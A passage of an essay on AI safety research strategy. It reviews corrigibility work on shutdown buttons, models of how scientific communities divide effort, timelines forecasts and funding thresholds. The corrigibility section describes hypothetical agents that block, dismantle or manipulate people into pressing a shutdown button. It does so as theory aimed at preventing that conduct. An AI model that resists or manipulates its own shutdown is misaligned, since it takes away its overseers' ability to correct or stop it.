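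*AFFINE*, by the organisers of a 2026 seminar in Bohemia, makes a new argument for foundational work: AI systems are becoming very good at well-defined problems, such as technical mathematics, so people should concentrate on finding the right problems to give them. Demski, one of the mentors, reports that recent models make sustained progress possible in a way that earlier ones did not. If so, MIRI's forecast about speed may need revising.

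The seminar also shows why funders find this research hard to judge. The organisers told the thirty participants not to aim for results within the month, because doing so would push them towards easier questions. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but that score doesn't measure whether they made progress on alignment. The organisers warn against paying much attention to the numbers.

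### The shutdown button and its spare parts

Research on error tolerance has had a partial revival under the name *corrigibility*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

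1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any new agents it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

These requirements are hard to meet by adjusting what the agent values. If the agent expects 100 points from finishing its task and 0 from shutting down, it has a reason to block the button. If shutting down is worth 150 points, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten people into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong's method of *utility indifference* gives the agent exactly 100 points for shutting down, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome.

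A small change can upset this balance. In Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an agent that could use the button's parts for something else dismantles the button if doing so raises the expected total from 100 to 101. According to Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), an indifferent agent also need not maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, make sure it receives instructions correctly, or avoid creating agents that ignore the button.

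Soares and colleagues examined several proposals, found each one lacking, and concluded that nobody had shown how to meet all five requirements. They did not prove that no proposal can work.

### Does corrigibility conflict with pursuing a goal?

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI made the stronger claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with goal-directed reasoning itself. An agent that is good at achieving goals is good at getting around obstacles, and shutdown is an obstacle to almost any goal. Developers could train the agent to make an exception for shutdown, but the exception wouldn't help it achieve its goals. If the agent later became more capable or redesigned itself, it would have reasons to drop the exception.

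This argument is strongest for an agent that judges every action by a single measure of success. *Absolutist AI* (2023) says corrigibility research had reached "something of an impasse" because many researchers expected advanced AI to work this way. It suggests giving AI absolute duties instead. An agent could then want people to leave the button alone but still have a duty not to interfere with it, so designers wouldn't have to balance the value of two outcomes exactly. Developers would still have to train an agent that keeps its duties even when breaking them would help it.

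Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, turns part of the pessimists' case into a theorem. It covers situations with three features:

- Shutting down earns the agent zero reward from then on.
- The agent can tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a number more than twice the normal maximum.
- Some catastrophes earn a positive reward because the reward function fails to reflect what people want.

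Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent that simply maximises its total reward meet all five requirements in every such situation. The result is limited because these situations give the agent strong reasons to misbehave, and a particular reward function might still work in a particular situation. The theorem is a good reason to change the design of the agent, which recent proposals do in different ways.

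### Thornley, Harms and Nayebi

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes and proposes training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would rather make five cups of coffee than three before a shutdown at noon, but has no preference between a history that ends at noon and one that ends at six. Thornley proves that this condition, together with some others, makes the agent ignore the probability of shutdown at each time and do as well as it can for every possible length. The agent then has no reason to guard against shutdown, because doing so would use up resources and leave it worse off at every length.

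Thornley and colleagues had already tested part of this idea on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively. These agents were far simpler than a language model. The theoretical guarantee also holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off in some way. An agent would still dismantle the shutdown button if it gained a little from the spare parts no matter when it was shut down.

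Max Harms of MIRI proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, an approach called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). An AI with a separate task always has something to lose from shutdown, but one that aims only to keep people in control of it does not. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers fix its remaining faults. Harms supports the proposal with arguments and a tentative formal definition, but not with a proof that training would produce such an AI. Harms later published a critique of the proposal, *Serious Flaws in CAST*.

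Nayebi's own solution gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for disobedience. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 73, truthfulness 42 and avoiding side effects 41. Waiting for permission scores +1 on deference, and disabling the switch and acting scores −1, so acting loses the agent 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most it could gain from the other three scores is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so it waits.

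Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent maximising the weighted total meets every requirement except the one about creating new agents, which doesn't apply. Another theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when training reproduces the five scores with small errors.

These are advances on 2015, but the single-round result follows largely from rewarding deference directly and heavily. The five scores are still added into one number. The hard part is training an AI system whose scores for deference and truthfulness remain accurate in unfamiliar situations, which Nayebi accepts is still a problem. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, so people have to notice when its actions would be harmful and switch it off.

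Other researchers have tried to make corrigibility less dependent on the agent's original goal. The off-switch argument from assistance games works only if the agent already aims to satisfy a person's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The method also works for an agent that knows it exists, whereas an earlier method had to leave the agent and its shutdown signals out of the world the agent reasoned about.

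Researchers have recovered part of the original aim of corrigibility research. They can now describe idealised agents that provably accept shutdown under stated conditions, and some small agents trained in grid worlds have shown the required behaviour. The claim that corrigibility is anti-natural concerns much more capable systems, which may redesign themselves. Neither the proofs nor the grid-world experiments settle whether training can make such systems corrigible.

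### A dataset of 323 events

A July 2026 dataset covers 323 events in AI safety, such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations, across 18 directions from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler also counted papers on the preprint server arXiv and sorted the directions by outcome. Interpretability, AI control and tests of AI systems' capabilities were rising. Reward modelling and value learning had been absorbed into ordinary machine learning. Agent foundations and early philosophical work on global risks had faded.

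A direction can disappear from lists of safety research because it succeeded. The dataset's last event for reward modelling is from 2017, but the number of papers on RLHF and related methods multiplied after 2021.

| Year | RLHF and related methods | Interpretability | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
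| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

RLHF papers increased 71-fold in four years. Interpretability papers increased about tenfold, slightly less than AI safety papers as a whole. The comparison is rough because each count comes from a different search.

The compiler warns that the counts depend heavily on the search terms. Removing the word "interpretability" from the interpretability search cut the total severalfold, because the word had brought in so much general machine learning work. The phrase "agent foundations" is much newer than the research it describes, so searches for it miss most of the early work. The compiler also collected events from recent years in more detail than those from early years, so a larger number of events may only reflect a more thorough search.

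Even the recent record has gaps. The last recorded event for agent foundations is MIRI's change of strategy in 2024, although Iliad had scheduled the Carnegie Mellon conference for March 2026. "Faded" therefore means that the dataset records little activity, whether or not the ideas were wrong. The dataset also can't be used to count the directions researchers were right to drop, because an idea that someone tried for a few months and gave up, as with many of the 190 in field A, would probably never have produced an event to record.

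## How to decide whether to stop, pause or continue a safety research direction

A funder can't use famous revivals to estimate how likely a dismissed idea is to recover, because nobody lists the ideas that people were right to drop. But philosophers of science have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s: how a research community should divide its effort when one approach looks worse than another and nobody is sure. Their models are very simple, but help identify the facts that matter.

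A funder can continue a direction, stop it with no plan to return, or pause it. Pausing means ending most of the work but keeping a small team, or at least a written record and a date to reconsider the direction.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means judging it better than its competitors, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces the current debate about which ideas are worth working on back to this distinction. A researcher can expect an approach to fail and still have good reason to pursue it, perhaps because a test would take few resources and success would be very valuable. *Rationally warranted promise* therefore treats pursuit as an economic question, weighing the resources it takes against the possible gains.

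In 1969 nobody had grounds to believe that networks with several layers would learn well. That was a poor reason not to pursue them, because researchers could have run the decisive experiments in 1970, as Papert later admitted.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, thought that Laudan's distinction didn't explain why a researcher who wants to find the truth would pursue a theory less likely to be true. A researcher working alone should choose the theory most likely to be true, because developing a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory makes sense only in a community where others are already working on the stronger one.

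Kitcher's example is the dispute between the phlogiston theory, which most European chemists believed in the 1770s, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose that an experiment in 1787 lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, the whole profession switches sides as soon as the news spreads, although the evidence has barely changed. Each chemist has acted reasonably, but nobody is left working on a theory that is almost as likely to be true.

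Kitcher also gives a real case that resembles the impossibility arguments in AI safety. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no available force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and geologists now accept that the continents move.

### Dividing twenty chemists between two methods

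To work out how many people should back the weaker approach, Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are N chemists, the best number to put on the stronger method is

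n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

unless this exceeds N, in which case everyone should use the stronger method. For example, take 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1.

| Chemists on the stronger and weaker methods | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 52% |
| 18 and 2 | 56% |
| 13 and 7 | 59% |

The best division has about a third of the chemists working on the weaker method, even though it is only half as promising as the stronger one. But if there are seven chemists or fewer, all of them should use the stronger method, because even the seventh adds more there than as the first person on the weaker one.

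The chemists would reach the 18–2 split by themselves if each wanted a prize for finding the structure and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of winning it. The first two people to leave the crowded method would improve their chances, but a third would not. Kitcher concluded that ambition can make a community more successful than a pure love of truth would.

In another version of the model, a method achieves little until enough people use it. No researcher then has a reason to switch to it alone, and the weaker method may never be tested properly. Kitcher's solution was to have a laboratory director move a whole group at once, and a funder can do the same with a grant. But if the entire workforce is too small to exhaust the stronger method, everyone should work on that one. Some safety directions have only a handful of full-time researchers, so Kitcher's argument gives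 limited support to spreading people over every idea that might work.

### Shared results and the stomach ulcer

Kitcher's chemists know the odds, but real researchers have to learn them from experiments. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to show how sharing results can interfere with this learning:

1. Each researcher starts with an opinion about which of two methods works better.
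2. In every round, each researcher uses the preferred method 1,000 times.
3. The researchers look at their own results and those of their contacts, then revise their opinions.

The success rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a run of bad luck could easily make the better method look worse. If everybody saw the unlucky results, they might all switch to the worse method and stop producing evidence about the better one. Researchers who each heard from only two neighbours took longer to agree, but they settled on the better method more often. Stubbornness gave similar protection, but researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all.

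Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Since the nineteenth century, some doctors had suspected bacteria and others had blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show spiral bacteria well. Ulcer researchers concentrated on acid for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers. Zollman thought the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

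Researchers have since found problems with both the model and the example. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model with a wider range of numbers. With ten researchers and success rates of 50% and 51%, limiting contact raised the chance of finding the better method by less than two percentage points. The benefit disappeared once the better method's success rate reached 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups whose members had few contacts always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

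The effect therefore requires few researchers, small batches of data and methods that work almost equally well. Rosenstock and colleagues say nobody knows how many real communities meet these conditions. A neglected safety direction could well meet the first two, but hiding results would be an odd way to address a shortage of evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to keep some researchers testing the less popular method and to set standards for how much data people need before they reject a method, both of which let everyone use all the data.

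The history of ulcer research doesn't fit either. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The search covered one database and only papers in English, but it is strong evidence that most researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer's study was published.

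Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other laboratories couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors also came to believe that stress caused the disease. Wide sharing spreads errors like Palmer's, but it also gives more people a chance to catch them. Two researchers had already warned about the stain in a paper that Palmer cited.

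The corrected story is closer to what happened in AI. Particular versions of an idea failed, a rival approach produced useful results, and hardly anyone rechecked the idea. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial theory still deserved work in the 1950s, when researchers already had good answers to the main objections. In Laudan's terms, doctors had reason to pursue the theory long before they had reason to accept it.

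### Ten trials and three research groups

A small calculation shows why a few early failures shouldn't settle the matter. Suppose a method is worth having if it succeeds more than half the time, and its true success rate is 55%. A group that tries it ten times will see four or fewer successes with probability

Σ C(10, i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(10−i) ≈ 0.26

where i runs from 0 to 4 and C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials succeed. About a quarter of such groups would therefore wrongly conclude that the method fails more often than it works.

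If three groups test the method independently, the probability that all three get this misleading result is 0.26³, or about 0.018. If two of the groups give up after reading the first group's paper, the probability stays at 0.26. The field then appears to have three negative verdicts but has evidence from only one experiment.

Independent tests also protect bad methods, as the same calculation for a true success rate of 45% shows.

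| Event | True rate 55% | True rate 45% |
|---|---|---|
| One group sees four or fewer successes | 26% | 50% |
| Three independent groups all do | 1.8% | 13% |
| At least one of the three sees five or more | 98% | 87% |

If every group that sees five or more successes carries on, at least one will continue with the bad method 87% of the time. This rule may be acceptable when another round of tests costs little, but it is a bad one for an expensive programme. Larger experiments reduce both kinds of mistake. With roughly 250 trials, a single group would have only a 5% chance of seeing a method with a 55% success rate succeed less than half the time.

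Separate groups also may not count as independent if they share a model, a dataset or a piece of code, because they can all fail for the same reason. Many teams could have examined the last layer of the original InceptionV1 and found its neurons unreadable, but researchers needed a retrained version to show that the network's design was at fault.

### The price of keeping a small team

Tests can also show that a method is blocked by a problem nobody currently knows how to solve. The funder then has to decide whether to keep a few people working on the method in case someone finds a solution.

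Suppose a small team costs £0.5 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that the obstacle falls. The existing team could then produce a useful result in one year, whereas new people would need three, because they would have to learn the subject and rebuild the tools. Each year of funding therefore brings success forward by an average of

0.05 × 2 years = 0.1 years

Keeping the team costs £0.5 million and brings the result forward by a tenth of a year, so it is worthwhile if having the result a year earlier is worth more than £5 million. That is probably not true of a minor improvement in a laboratory technique, but a method that could prevent a serious accident with a widely used AI system is worth far more than that.

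The 5% is the least reliable number in the calculation. It implies an average wait of 20 years, a little shorter than the 25 years between Hawkins's remark in 1961 that nobody could train intermediate layers and the 1986 paper on backpropagation. But measuring the wait from a successful revival overstates the odds, because it leaves out obstacles that were never overcome. If the true chance is 1% a year, the team is worth keeping only if succeeding a year earlier is worth more than £25 million.

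### Forecasts of late 2026

The calculation also depends on the result still mattering when it arrives, and forecasters disagree widely about how long AI safety researchers have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

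Respondents to a survey from the spring expected a much later date. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Both groups answered before the evidence of faster AI research that most influenced Lifland and colleagues.

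Suppose a safety result is useful only until AI reaches a certain level, and the obstacle to getting that result is removed in mid-2027. The team would have its result in mid-2028, but newcomers would not have theirs until mid-2030.

| Result stops mattering at the end of | Extra use gained by keeping the team | Team pays if a year of use is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | No amount is enough |
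| 2028 | 6 months | £20 million |
| 2029 | 18 months | £6.7 million |
| 2030 or later | 2 years | £5 million |

Nobody knows which row applies, so a funder has to average over them. If there is a 35% chance that the result stops mattering at the end of 2027, and otherwise it matters until at least 2030, the threshold rises from £5 million to about £7.7 million. If the chance is 65%, it rises to about £14.3 million. Even that is less than three times the original threshold, so a funder would drop teams that were barely worth keeping but still keep those whose success would be worth hundreds of millions.

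A deadline a few years away can strengthen the case for keeping a team. The value of some results depends on whether they arrive by a certain date, for example before a company hands its research over to AI. If that date is the end of 2028 or 2029 and the obstacle is removed in mid-2027, only the existing team will finish in time. Keeping the team for 2027 costs £0.5 million and gives a 5% chance of getting the result, so it is worthwhile if the result is worth more than £10 million. If the date is 2030 or later, newcomers would also finish in time.

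Urgency also affects how a community should divide its researchers. In Kitcher's model of rival theories, suppose the favourite has a 60% chance of being right. If everyone works on it, the community gains 100 points if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, an average gain of 20. If researchers divide between the theories, the community has a 70% chance of finding out which is right, but the delay reduces the gain to 50 points. The average is then 35, so dividing is better. If delay cuts the 50 points to 25, the average falls to 17.5, and everyone should work on the favourite.

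AI could also change the other numbers. If AI systems could teach newcomers so well that keeping a team saved two months instead of two years, the threshold would rise from £5 million to £60 million. But AI might remove obstacles faster too. If the yearly chance of removal rose from 5% to 20% as well, the threshold would fall to £15 million.

Disbanding a team because of one forecast would be unwise. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they shortened their timelines sharply. A funder can't easily reassemble a team that quickly if its specialists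 have taken other jobs.

### A procedure for making the decision

The cases from perceptrons to single neurons suggest six steps for anyone thinking of dropping a direction.

1. Write down exactly what the critics claim, including the method, the task, the inputs and how sure they are. Readers of *Perceptrons*, for example, mistook a guess about multilayer networks for a theorem.
2. Find the assumption that matters most and test it as cheaply as possible. Experiments with people did this for the debate theorem's assumption of unlimited computing power. For a failed experiment, the best test is often to change the part most likely to be at fault and run it again.
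3. Separate the aim from the method. At DeepMind, sparse autoencoders disappointed, but a simple linear probe still detected harmful requests.
4. Record what would reopen the question, and describe a result instead of a way of getting it. Minsky and Papert had suggested a powerful convergence theorem, but backpropagation revived the field without one. A better condition would have been "a network learns from examples a task that no single-layer network can do".
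5. Set a date to look again and make a named person responsible for it. The date should depend on how fast the main obstacle is changing. A year may be too long for a method that needs more capable AI, whereas a method blocked by a theorem may not need another look for a decade.
6. Retest early if tools or costs change. Someone who judged the cost of software proofs in 2026 by the labour that went into seL4 would have badly overestimated it. The original team can make a retest much cheaper by keeping its code, its data and the simple baseline that its method failed to beat.

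These steps often make the choice fairly clear. Continuing makes sense if an affordable experiment could change the minds of informed people on either side. Pausing makes sense if the obstacle might go away, as a high cost or a missing tool might. Stopping is right when a theorem rules out the aim itself, as Turing's result rules out a program that can judge whether each possible AI system is harmful. It is also right when quite different versions of a method have failed for a reason that someone can explain and that is unlikely to change.

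The steps favour keeping options open because they are based mostly on research directions that were later revived. They need to be weighed against the reasons for giving up.

### The case for stopping

The most common reason is that good researchers are scarce. If a team would otherwise produce safety work worth £2 million a year, keeping it on the stalled direction costs £2 million a year, not just the £0.5 million in salaries, and the threshold in the earlier calculation rises from £5 million to £20 million. Spreading people thinly may also leave every direction with too few to make progress, as in Kitcher's model with a critical mass. A good written record may then be a better way to pause a direction than keeping two people on it.

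Safety research can also do harm by providing false reassurance. For example, a failed method for detecting deception may persuade a company to release a dangerous system. Some saliency maps looked convincing for years although they barely depended on what the network had learned. Suppose a stalled method has a 1% chance each year of causing a mistake that costs £100 million. That adds an expected £1 million to the team's yearly cost and raises the threshold from £5 million to £15 million. The remedy may be to continue the research but forbid anyone to cite the method as evidence of safety. If the funder can't enforce that rule, stopping may be better.

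Finally, a programme can survive by lowering its aims until it is certain to meet them. Each reduction may be sensible, as it was for Abbeel and Ng and later for RLHF. But if the programme keeps the money and prestige attached to the old aim, outsiders may think somebody is still working on it. ARIA avoided much of this danger by publicly explaining its move from guarantees for powerful AI towards verified firewalls.

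A funder can treat each lowered aim as a new proposal and compare it with every other use of the money. For example, the funder should compare a verified firewall with other ways of protecting a power station. The funder still needs to decide separately whether to stop, pause or continue work on the original aim.
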